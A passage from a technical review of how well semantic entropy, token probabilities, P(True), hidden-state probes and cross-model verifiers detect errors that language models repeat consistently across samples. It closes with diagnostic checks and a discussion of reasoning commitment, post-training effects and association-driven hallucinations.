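Every measure did worse on repeated errors for every model and dataset. Semantic entropy lost between 0.33 and 0.47, while probes tested on the same dataset lost between 0.06 and 0.14.

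Semantic entropy can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary. Suppose that every repeated error has an entropy of zero and that a share $v$ of the right answers has a higher entropy. No error can then look more suspect than a right answer. The best it can do is tie with one, and a tie counts as half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1-v}{2}$$

If 20% of the right answers vary, the AUROC is 0.40. The lowest score in the test, 0.363 for Mistral on science questions, would correspond to about 27%. Two scores were above 0.5, which the formula cannot produce, probably because the entropy calculation used ten samples, perhaps newly drawn, rather than fifteen, and because the original estimator also reflects differences in wording.

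The same imbalance can help a probe, because every answer that varies in the set with repeated errors is correct. A trained probe can therefore learn to treat signs of variation as evidence of correctness. For Mistral on science questions, reversing the semantic entropy score would give an AUROC of 0.64, while the probe reached 0.77. In the other seven cases, the reversed score would reach at most 0.56, so this shortcut cannot explain most of the probes' success.

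These probes also trained only on repeated errors. A probe used for monitoring would normally train on a mixture in which most errors vary across samples, so it might do worse on repeated errors than the probes in the table.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) examined the circularity of using agreement between samples both to select repeated errors and to test whether they can be detected. They drew three samples per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers matched. Disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on these errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on the others. They warn that this gap is partly a result of how they sorted the errors, because the disagreement score is nearly the same quantity they used for sorting. When they instead measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning, the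 gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained for all four models on all three datasets. These measures still compare the same three samples, so they are only partly independent of the sorting.

Their stricter test used information from one run at a time. Two of their models were diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. The researchers recorded when each answer token became fixed and how confident the model was at that point. A classifier trained on these records separated repeated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79. It did better on errors that varied across samples in all six comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only four.

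An older result seems to show the opposite. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, found that probes worked better when a model's answers varied less. They asked six models for dates and places, such as the year George Washington died, usually repeating each question 20 times. They then sorted the questions by the variance of the answers, divided them into overlapping groups, and trained a separate probe on each group. The rank correlation between variance and probe performance ranged from −0.66 to −1.00, although the overlap between groups makes the trend look smoother than it is.

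The two results are compatible because the 2025 probes predicted the true date or place, while Tan and colleagues' probes predicted whether an answer was right. A model that has learned when Washington died will give the same year each time, and a probe can recover that year from its hidden states. This doesn't show that errors are easier to detect from hidden states when the model repeats them.

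### Keeping only repeated answers

The cleanest test uses only answers that the model repeats across samples, whether right or wrong, so that no detector can benefit from variation between samples. Wang did this in the study of financial questions, using answers that eight further samples had all matched. The table compares four kinds of detector on these answers.

| AUROC on repeated answers | Best single output score | Combined output scores | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
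|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The output scores were P(True) and three versions of token probability. Wang trained the combined score on the same labeled answers as the probe, so the probe's lead of 0.11 to 0.16 over it does not come from access to labels. On a second financial dataset, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.71, while the best single output measure for each model scored 0.59 to 0.63. That dataset had only 44 to 74 repeated errors per model, too few to establish a lead for two of the three models.

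The probe used before the answer read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and it still had most of the advantage. For Llama, reading the answer as well added only 0.003. Much of what these probes detect must therefore concern the question, such as whether it is a kind the model often gets wrong, rather than doubt about a particular answer. Surface features of the text also contribute. In a smaller pilot, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached 0.625 over all answers. Wang therefore recommends comparing probes with about 0.63 instead of 0.5.

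The probes outperformed the combined output scores most on computation errors and sign errors. In computation errors, which made up 38% to 53% of the repeated errors, the model found the right figures but applied the wrong operation or made an arithmetic mistake. Probes detected these with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the output scores. In sign errors, where the answer had the right size but the wrong sign, the probes scored 0.74 to 0.81 and the output scores 0.47 to 0.61. Some of the repeated errors were statements that the filing did not contain the figure, which are easy to detect, but removing them changed the probes' lead by only about 0.01.

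An AUROC near 0.77 could arise whether about half of repeated errors leave an internal trace or nearly all do. About half might be unmistakable while the rest look exactly like right answers, or nearly all might look slightly more suspect than right answers, with a wide overlap. In the review results for Qwen, 79% of the most suspect 5% of repeated answers were wrong. That is closer to the second case, where about 69% would be wrong if scores followed two bell curves of equal width, than to the first, where all would be.

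Many repeated errors therefore show up in internal measures, but the signal is usually weak. Wang flagged the most suspect 30% of Qwen's repeated answers. This missed 40% of the repeated errors, and their scores were in the same range as those of nearly four-fifths of the right answers.

The internal signal also depended on the task. When a probe was trained on one financial dataset and tested on the other, its score fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it typically did worse than the output scores available for the test dataset. In the test by Tan and colleagues, moving between trivia and science lowered the score by at most 0.12, and by almost nothing in two of the eight cases.

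All these probes need marked answers. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, tested an internal measure that does not. They start from the idea that a fact learned from many texts should withstand small disturbances better than an error memorised from a few. They compute the gradient $g$, which describes how the weights in the model's last block would have to change to make its answer more likely. They then add random noise to the vectors that represent the question and compute the gradient again, as $g'$. The score is

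$$S = \lVert g \rVert \,\bigl(1-\cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

so an answer looks suspect if the first gradient is large and the noise turns it in a different direction. On answers that two older Llama models gave consistently in five samples, the AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 to 0.71.

Some of the answers must still have varied across samples, which weakens the test. If every answer had been fully repeated, entropy computed from counts would have been zero for each one, and its AUROC would have been exactly 0.5. Instead, it reached 0.76 in one case, only 0.005 below the new measure. The new measure's gradient also shrinks as an answer's probability approaches one, so the measure partly repeats information already in the token probabilities. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that it may also flag rare facts that are true.

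### Adding a second model

Because even the best probes did worse on repeated errors, Tan and colleagues tried adding information from another model. Their cross-model probe gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and feeds the verifier's hidden state to a probe of its own. If $s_M$ is the error score from the first model's probe and $s_V$ the score from the verifier's, the combined score is

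$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, on validation data. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an answer that scores 0.3 on the first probe and 0.8 on the second gets a combined score of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50.

Adding a verifier to the probe raised the AUROC on repeated errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones. Larger verifiers helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, the probe alone scored 0.866. Adding Qwen2.5-3B raised this to 0.871, while adding Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.951. Larger verifiers worked best with a higher $\lambda$, which gives the first model's hidden states less weight.

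Checking one model's answers with another model's probe is a practical way to find errors, but it provides no evidence that the first model was internally unsure of its answer. If Llama's probe classifies as wrong an answer that Qwen repeats, the simplest explanation is that Llama, a much larger model, has information that Qwen lacks.

The method depends on the two models making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues checked this by comparing Qwen2.5-7B with five other models. The other models gave the same wrong answer in every sample for 5.4% to 14.2% of Qwen's repeated errors on trivia and 13.3% to 28.7% on science. These figures leave out cases where the other model shared the mistake but sometimes gave a different answer.

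Other studies report much more overlap. On a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models agreed well above chance when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some high-agreement errors on 46 graduate-level science questions, though the sample is small and the answer key may be wrong for some questions.

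Much of the conflict comes from using different denominators. Suppose one model repeats 100 errors, and a second model gets 70 of those questions right and 30 wrong. If the second makes the same mistake on 26 of the 30, the models agree on 87% of the questions both get wrong, but the second shares only 26% of the first one's errors. Multiple-choice tests also have few wrong options, so models can pick the same one by chance. Still, a model used as a verifier will probably miss the errors it shares with the model it checks, so its approval is weak evidence in subjects where models tend to share misconceptions.

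### What hidden states add to the output

A probe can score well by detecting information already available in the output. Li and colleagues guarded against this with the combined output baseline described earlier. They trained a separate classifier on each of the baseline's five parts, one of which was a group of generation signals such as token probabilities and agreement between samples. They trained another classifier to combine the five scores. Then they added a sixth score, from hidden states, and measured the change in AUROC.

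| Task and model | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recalling codes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| The same, with Llama's full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

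On the recall task, a detector using only hidden states had an AUROC of 0.94, but reporting that score alone would hide that the hidden states added almost nothing to the output. A better way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised their AUROC to 0.978 when used alone, but the gain from adding them to the output rose only to 0.004. The baseline AUROC was already 0.989, so no addition could have raised it by more than 0.011.

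A weak baseline can make hidden states seem more useful than they are. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its AUROC fell to 0.568 and the apparent gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. But the AUROC of the detector combining the baseline with hidden states fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A large gain may therefore only mean that the baseline lacked useful signals.

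These gains were measured across all answers, and they could be larger on repeated ones, where agreement across samples no longer helps. Li and colleagues planned to report results by level of confidence, but a fault in one of their probability features made that analysis unusable. Wang's comparison covers repeated answers, but its combined output score omits the text of the question and answer. No study here combines the two designs, so it is still unclear how much hidden states add on repeated answers once a classifier uses all the other information.

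### Evaluations that favour probes

In some experiments, probes look nearly perfect and sampling looks useless because of how the researchers built the test. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared both kinds of method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight. Probes had an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000 on four datasets, while no method based on sampling exceeded 0.541.

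In this test, the datasets, not the models, supplied a true and a false answer to each question, and the probe read the model's hidden state after each answer. The sampling methods used only the question and measured how much the model's own answers varied. In the time-zone example, the supplied answers would be "France" and "Russia", and fifteen samples of the model's own answer would give both the same agreement score. A score that is the same for a question's true and false answers has an AUROC of 0.5, however well it predicts the model's own mistakes. Aiersilan makes the same point and attributes the low sampling scores to the protocol rather than to the methods themselves.

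The probe's high score shows that the hidden states differ when a model reads true and false statements, but a monitor has to detect errors in the answers a model produces. A model might distinguish "France" from "Russia" when reading them and still produce "Russia" every time without any sign of doubt.

Other features of the design may have raised the scores further. Aiersilan reports the best of about thirty layers for each model and dataset, with only about 80 test items each. Another language model wrote the false answers in the dataset where probes reached about 0.998, so a probe could learn to recognise their style. On the same dataset, a simple measure of attention in the model's first block scored up to 0.94. Differences in length or wording could produce such a score so early in the network, though Aiersilan thinks it shows attention settling on the supporting evidence. A fourth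 dataset had 200 true statements built from only 78 facts, so the training and test sets almost certainly shared many facts.

### Judging a claim that the model "internally knew"

The evidence behind such a claim is often a single AUROC. These checks help to decide what it supports:

1. Find out who wrote the answers. If a dataset supplied them, the test concerns how the model reads statements, and says little about errors it makes itself.
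2. Check that the right answers were repeated too. Count-based semantic entropy, computed from the samples that selected the answers, should then score exactly 0.5. A higher or lower score means that some answers varied.
3. Look for the number of samples and the temperature. Five matching answers at a low temperature do not establish that the model has a settled answer.
4. Look at how the researchers split the data and chose the layer. Questions about the same document or fact should stay on one side of the split, and the test answers should play no part in choosing the layer.
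5. Compare the probe with a strong baseline that includes the question, the answer's text, token probabilities and P(True), and with a probe on an untrained copy of the model.
6. Ask for the score of a probe that reads only the prompt. If it does about as well, the signal is mostly about the question.
7. Look for a test on another dataset, without retraining.
8. Check whether a second model contributed to the score. If it did, the knowledge may be the second model's.
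9. Separate a prediction of error from knowledge of the truth. A low probe score for "Russia" is no sign that the model has "France" stored anywhere. To support the word "knew", researchers would have to show that the same model gives the right answer under other conditions, as Simhi and colleagues did before they counted an error as one made despite knowledge.

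## Finding out why the measures disagree

When a model repeats an answer that gets a low confidence score on an internal measure, the cause may lie in the sampling settings, the measure, the prompt or the model's training. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks. Drawing samples at another temperature is easy, but comparing a model with an earlier version of itself requires weights that many companies never release. Several causes can act together, so confirming one doesn't rule out the others.

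| Possible cause | Check | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature or too few samples | Draw more samples at temperature 1 without discarding tokens | The answer starts to vary |
| Probability split over wordings | Add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning | The total is high |
| Misleading or garbled prompt | Remove the added text or correct the typing errors, then sample again | The answer changes |
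| Probe outside its training data | Mark one or two hundred answers to similar questions | The probe's AUROC on them is near 0.5 |
| Knowledge that does not reach the output | Score other candidate answers to questions with known answers | The true answer scores above the repeated one |
| Commitment during reasoning | Stop the reasoning at several points and force an answer | The answer looks certain only after a particular step |
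| Post-training that sharpened the outputs | Ask the base model the same question | The base model's answers vary |

### Sampling settings and wording

Sampling can miss another likely answer when the temperature is low or there are few samples. Matta and colleagues found that going from 4 to 16 samples per question reduced the calibration error of a sampling-based score from 0.436 to 0.339 across six models. If an answer starts to vary with more samples at temperature 1, sampling and the internal measure now agree that the model is unsure.

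If the answer still never varies, its total probability over all wordings must be high, and a single wording can have low probability only because the model phrases the answer in several ways. For short, direct answers, these two checks therefore resolve nearly every conflict between sampling and token probability. P(True) and probes can still contradict the samples because they come from separate computations.

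These measures can also change with the wording of an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. P(True) was 0.941 for "BMW", 0.980 for "BMW Group" and only 0.245 for "BMW engines", although all three name the same wrong company. It is worth scoring the same answer in two or three other wordings before treating a low P(True) as doubt about it.

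### What the prompt contains

A model may repeat a false answer because the prompt contains it. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three models questions without a passage, with a helpful passage, and with a passage that another model had written to mislead. They sampled fifteen answers per question in each condition. Without a passage, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as president of the United States. When given a passage in which "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named him instead.

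With misleading passages, the models got many questions wrong in nearly every sample. On questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, their token uncertainty stayed low or fell, although a conflict between the passage and what they had learned in training might be expected to raise it. The score averaged only the most confident tokens in each answer, so it could have missed uncertainty about a single name. The prompt also told the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources, and a false answer such as "Oliver Trump" accurately reported the passage, so there was little reason for uncertainty to rise.

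Sampling again without the passage shows whether it caused the repetition. Zhou and colleagues tested their probes only on questions without added passages, so their results don't show whether hidden states would have revealed the error.

Typing errors in the prompt can also make a model less accurate without making it much less confident. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, studied this mainly in diffusion language models. They swapped characters in 400 grade-school maths problems. In one of these models, LLaDA 8B, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, while average confidence in the answer tokens fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. That confidence also became worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, with its AUROC falling from 0.666 to 0.575.

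A probe on the hidden states could tell prompts with typing errors from clean ones almost perfectly, but its score hardly predicted whether an answer was right (0.533), because it reflected the question rather than the answer. A correctness probe on the answer's hidden states did better, at 0.665. Yadav and colleagues use the term "representation confidence gap" for the difference between what can be learned from the hidden states and what can be learned from the model's confidence.

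With garbled prompts, poor ranking of answers is a bigger problem than overconfidence, which rescaling can correct. LLaDA, a diffusion model, had a confidence above 0.95 on 99.2% of its errors with these prompts, compared with 2.2% for Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model. Rescaling LLaDA's confidence with a higher temperature cut its share to 0.4% but left the order of the answers, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Ranking also got worse for Llama, whose AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.628, though a probe raised it to 0.721. Both diffusion models in the study ranked garbled questions worse than both ordinary ones, but four models are too few for a general claim about the two types.

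Sampling worked better than the probe. One extra answer from LLaDA gave an AUROC of 0.711 and ten gave 0.842, so many of the errors must have varied between samples. Token confidence was the misleading measure here, and repeated sampling would have revealed that. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model turns a garbled question into a coherent one and then solves that consistently. If so, it must often repair the question differently each time, because otherwise the samples would have agreed on the wrong answer.

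### A probe away from its training data

A low probe score may only mean that the input is unlike the probe's training data. The tests by Srey and colleagues showed how much accuracy probes can lose on a new type of task. The correctness probe for LLaDA was more robust to new kinds of typing error. After training on clean text and text with swapped characters, it also worked on prompts with inserted characters or wrong keys. But it needed retraining for a new task, and even then it beat token confidence on only five of eleven benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, it lowered the AUROC by 0.070.

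Cross-validation on the training data partly predicted where the probe would fail. The probe's advantage in cross-validation was at least 0.109 on the five benchmarks where it helped and at most 0.081 on the other six. Yadav and colleagues consider this a weak rule because it rests on eleven cases and a narrow margin, but it takes almost no effort to apply.

The direct way to check the probe is to grade a sample of answers to the questions the monitor actually faces. If the probe's AUROC on that sample is close to 0.5, a low score is not evidence that the answer is wrong. A good AUROC is not enough, because a general downward shift in the scores would still push many correct answers below a fixed threshold.

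### Knowledge that does not reach the output

If the probe works on the questions at hand, its low score may mean that the model encodes a better answer than the one it gives. Gekhman and colleagues measure this by comparing answers to the same question in pairs. For a question $q$, they take every pair of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and compute the share in which the right one gets the higher score:

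$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs and $S$ is the scoring method. The bus question had two right candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Token probability ordered three of the eight correctly, so $K_q$ was 0.375. P(True) ordered five correctly, and a probe ordered all eight correctly. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its internal computations gets a clearly higher average than every score based on its output probabilities, including P(True).

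The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, which another model graded for correctness. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among them, so the researchers added it to the list. The probe's average was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so it depends heavily on the model.

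On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The most surprising cases were the 9% of questions on which the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to give the true answer a probability below 0.01. More sampling would hardly help in these cases. Choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the samples.

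The thousand wrong answers can differ, so the 9% is not a rate of repeated errors. A model that does not produce the correct name of an author's spouse might give hundreds of different names. Even "BMW", with its probability of 0.761, would appear fifteen times in a row at temperature 1 only about 2% of the time.

An answer can also rank first without the model knowing it. The probe's top score on the bus question was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so it scored even its top-ranked answer as slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Chance also explains some of the correct rankings, since a random ranking puts the true answer above five wrong ones one time in six. The study does show that these models often encode information that separates right from wrong answers to the same question but has little influence on which answer they write.

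A researcher can test this explanation on questions with known answers by using the probe to score the repeated answer and other candidates. The explanation is more likely if the true answer scores higher than the repeated one, and more likely still if the model gives the true answer under another prompt or after steering. If every candidate scores low, the probe has probably detected that the model doesn't know the answer.

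### Commitment during reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they answer can show either kind of disagreement. Suppose a model takes route A with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.4. Route A leads to the answer 12 and route B to 15, and at the end of either route the model states its answer with probability 0.99. The final token looks almost certain, but the samples split about 60–40. The 0.99 applies only once the model has chosen a route, and the probability of an answer over all routes $r$ is

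$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

A monitor can miss the split if it keeps one chain of reasoning fixed and resamples only the final answer, because fifteen such samples would all agree 86% of the time. It therefore has to resample the reasoning as well.

The reverse happens when every chain of reasoning leads to the same answer. If the model makes five choices between two equally likely steps, there are 32 possible chains, each with a probability of about 3%. If they all lead to 12, every sample agrees, although token entropy is high at each choice. A monitor that averages entropy over the chain would classify this answer as consistent but internally uncertain. The uncertainty may be only about which method to use, which is harmless if all the methods are sound.

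*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows the first effect in models that read both images and text. In its experiments, a model reasoned and answered several times in one conversation, with all its earlier text still in its context. After one round, the probability of the answer rose almost to one, but accuracy did not improve. This happened even when the reasoning only pointed towards the answer without containing it word for word.

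In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested when a model settles on an answer by cutting off its reasoning after each sentence and making it answer at once. They used three recent open-weight models on maths, logic and science problems. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often went on to express doubt and recheck their work, but this barely changed the probability of the final answer. Doubt expressed late in the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model has not settled on an answer.

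Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed numbers in the text up to the jump. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively, so the later text still had some influence. They kept only chains in which reasoning had raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, so the results mainly describe successful reasoning and may not hold for repeated errors.

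Before the jump, a model often held one or more temporary answers with fairly high confidence. Separate chains for the same problem tended to pass through the same temporary answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. These temporary answers can therefore be as repeatable as the final one.

Reading commitment from hidden states requires more care than forcing an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a readable answer does not show that the model has settled on it, because the model may simply be about to write it. In one example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the probability of Qwen2.5-14B's answer rose from 0.00 to 1.00 only at the step that stated the answer, although an earlier step contained the actual inference. In another, the measured commitment was to one answer, but the written solution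 arrived at a value that matched none of the options.

The second pattern, uncertain steps followed by a confident ending, also appears in wrong answers. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked several kinds of uncertainty through the reasoning of five small models. At each token, they measured uncertainty about the next token and about the eventual answer. They summarised each series by its level early, midway and late, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A classifier using these features predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on grade-school maths, and 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone. On logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 depending on the model.

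Wrong chains were generally more uncertain than correct ones, and their uncertainty fell less steeply. The exception was a measure that estimates how much a probability would change if the model's weights changed slightly. Low values supposedly mean that the training data support the output well. In wrong chains, this measure was higher for the steps but lower for the final answer. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as weakly supported steps leading to a wrong answer that the training data support well, but this interpretation depends on an approximation they cannot strictly verify. They also took only one greedy chain per question, so it is unknown whether the models would have repeated these answers. If they did, high uncertainty in the steps would be a useful warning that the final token does not provide.

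A correctness probe may miss this kind of failure. Subhnil, Belkhiter and Miehling (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, applied a calibrated probe to wrong chains from an 8B model. With a cutoff at the midpoint, the probe missed 81% of cases where a single step had made the chain unrecoverable and 47% of cases where another attempt would have succeeded. A probe with a different training design, using the same hidden states, reversed the order of the two. A researcher therefore can't tell from a probe's score which kind of failure occurred.

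### What post-training does to agreement

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program marks as correct. Post-training can make the model give the same answer more often across samples without making its answers more accurate.

Suppose the available evidence leaves a 70% chance that answer X is right and a 30% chance that Y is. Pre-training penalises a model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the true text. The expected penalty is lowest if the model gives X a probability of 0.7, so its samples reflect the evidence. Now suppose that training pays one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that gives X with probability $q$ can expect

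$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

points, which is highest at $q = 1$. The best policy is to answer X every time, although X is wrong 30% of the time. In practice, training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the result as redistributing probability within what the base model could already produce.

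Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, developed the first half of this argument into a theory, which predicts that a base model's sample agreement will match its accuracy if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferred and rejected answers.

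Reasoning caused the opposite calibration error in base models, making them underconfident. On grade-school maths, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a small majority of the samples, so agreement understated accuracy. This fits the theory, since a model usually can't predict the result of a calculation before doing it.

Other evidence on post-training is mixed. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version further trained on human preferences. Calibration error improved slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than guessing. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, using agreement among ten samples on trivia questions. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in a model trained first on worked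 examples and then by reinforcement learning. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in a model trained only by reinforcement learning, and by 0.073 and 0.015 in two models trained only on examples.

The last result seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that training models to imitate examples did little harm to calibration. But in the newer study, models learned from the examples to write long reasoning, which should disturb calibration according to the theory. The study also had only one or two models for each training method, and they differed in family and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the method.

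Yao and colleagues also looked for chains that kept returning to the same mistaken idea. Among wrong answers to hard factual questions, this happened in 17.8% for the model trained only by reinforcement learning and 5.6% for the model with both kinds of training. This is repetition within a single chain, and their example ends without a valid answer, so it shouldn't be counted as agreement between samples.

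Post-training could explain a consistent but internally uncertain answer if the outputs moved to 100% while the hidden states still carried the original 70%, but the evidence for this is thin. Yao and colleagues report that probes became less accurate in models with only one kind of training, which would mean that the internal signal had faded too. But nine of the ten probe accuracies in their table are identical to the models' accuracies on the trivia questions. This suggests a mistake in the table, so it doesn't support either the view that the signal fades or the view that it persists.

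To test whether post-training caused the repetition, a researcher can give the base model the same question with a few example answers and sample it at temperature 1. If the base model gives varying answers and the finished model always gives the same one, post-training probably sharpened the output. If both repeat the answer, the cause predates post-training. Where the base model isn't available, rewording the question is a partial substitute. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base model, so rewording may reveal some of the variation that resampling misses.

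Post-training can also distort P(True). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that assistant models are much more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user supplies it. Presenting the repeated answer both ways would show how much of a high P(True) comes from this effect. A change to training may also help. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding right answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. If this works, the model should repeat some errors less consistently, which would let sampling catch them.

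### Errors with no sign of doubt

Some repeated errors pass all these checks because the samples agree and the internal measures indicate no uncertainty. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can produce such errors through nearly the same process as correct answers. A model that has often read "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may use that association both to correctly complete a sentence about where Obama studied and to say, wrongly, that he was born there.

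To identify such errors, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete statements about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to later tokens, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on what the model associates with that person. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. For Llama, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) were associated.

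They trained separate detectors on each kind of error and tested them against right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Measure | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
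| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The measures other than sample agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors and from 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Right answers and associated errors both had low next-token entropy and were concentrated among well-known people. Associated errors made up about 29% of all errors for the most popular group and about 1% for the least popular. Users probably ask about well-known people more often, so associated errors may be more common in practice than the overall figure of 16%.

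Cheang and colleagues then tried to train the models to refuse instead of giving a wrong answer. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new cases of that kind. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new associated cases. The version trained on unassociated errors refused associated errors about as often (28%) as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

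They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Their sorting of the errors makes this contrast somewhat sharper. They selected associated errors for depending on the person's name more than right answers do on average, so any detector that relies on this dependence was bound to do poorly on them. Measurements at other points in the network also showed that these errors overlap with right answers, which makes the conclusion more credible. But the best probe scored 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, which is clearly above chance, so some information about truth remains, at least in these two older models.

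The idea that models "know what they don't know" combines the ability to detect that there is nothing relevant to recall with the ability to detect that what the model recalls is wrong. The high scores on unassociated errors are good evidence for the first ability. The second looks weak and depends on the task. The probes in Tan et al. and Wang mostly scored above 0.69 on repeated errors, so many repeated errors must be easier to detect than the associated errors here. Repeated errors are probably a mixture, and those no probe flags may largely be errors of association.

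The pairwise results from Gekhman and colleagues are compatible with this. A probe may give "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace the same high score as many true answers to other questions, but it might still rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago" when the two are compared directly. The bus example suggests that this can happen, since the probe put both right answers first even though "B58" is strongly associated with BMW. But this is one example, and a proper test would apply the pairwise ranking to a large set of associated errors.

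The probe results still support treating a low score as a warning if the probe has been accurate on similar questions, but they give much less support for treating a high score as reassurance. If a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace in all fifteen samples, with a high token probability and a high probe score, the most reliable way to find the error is to check an outside source.

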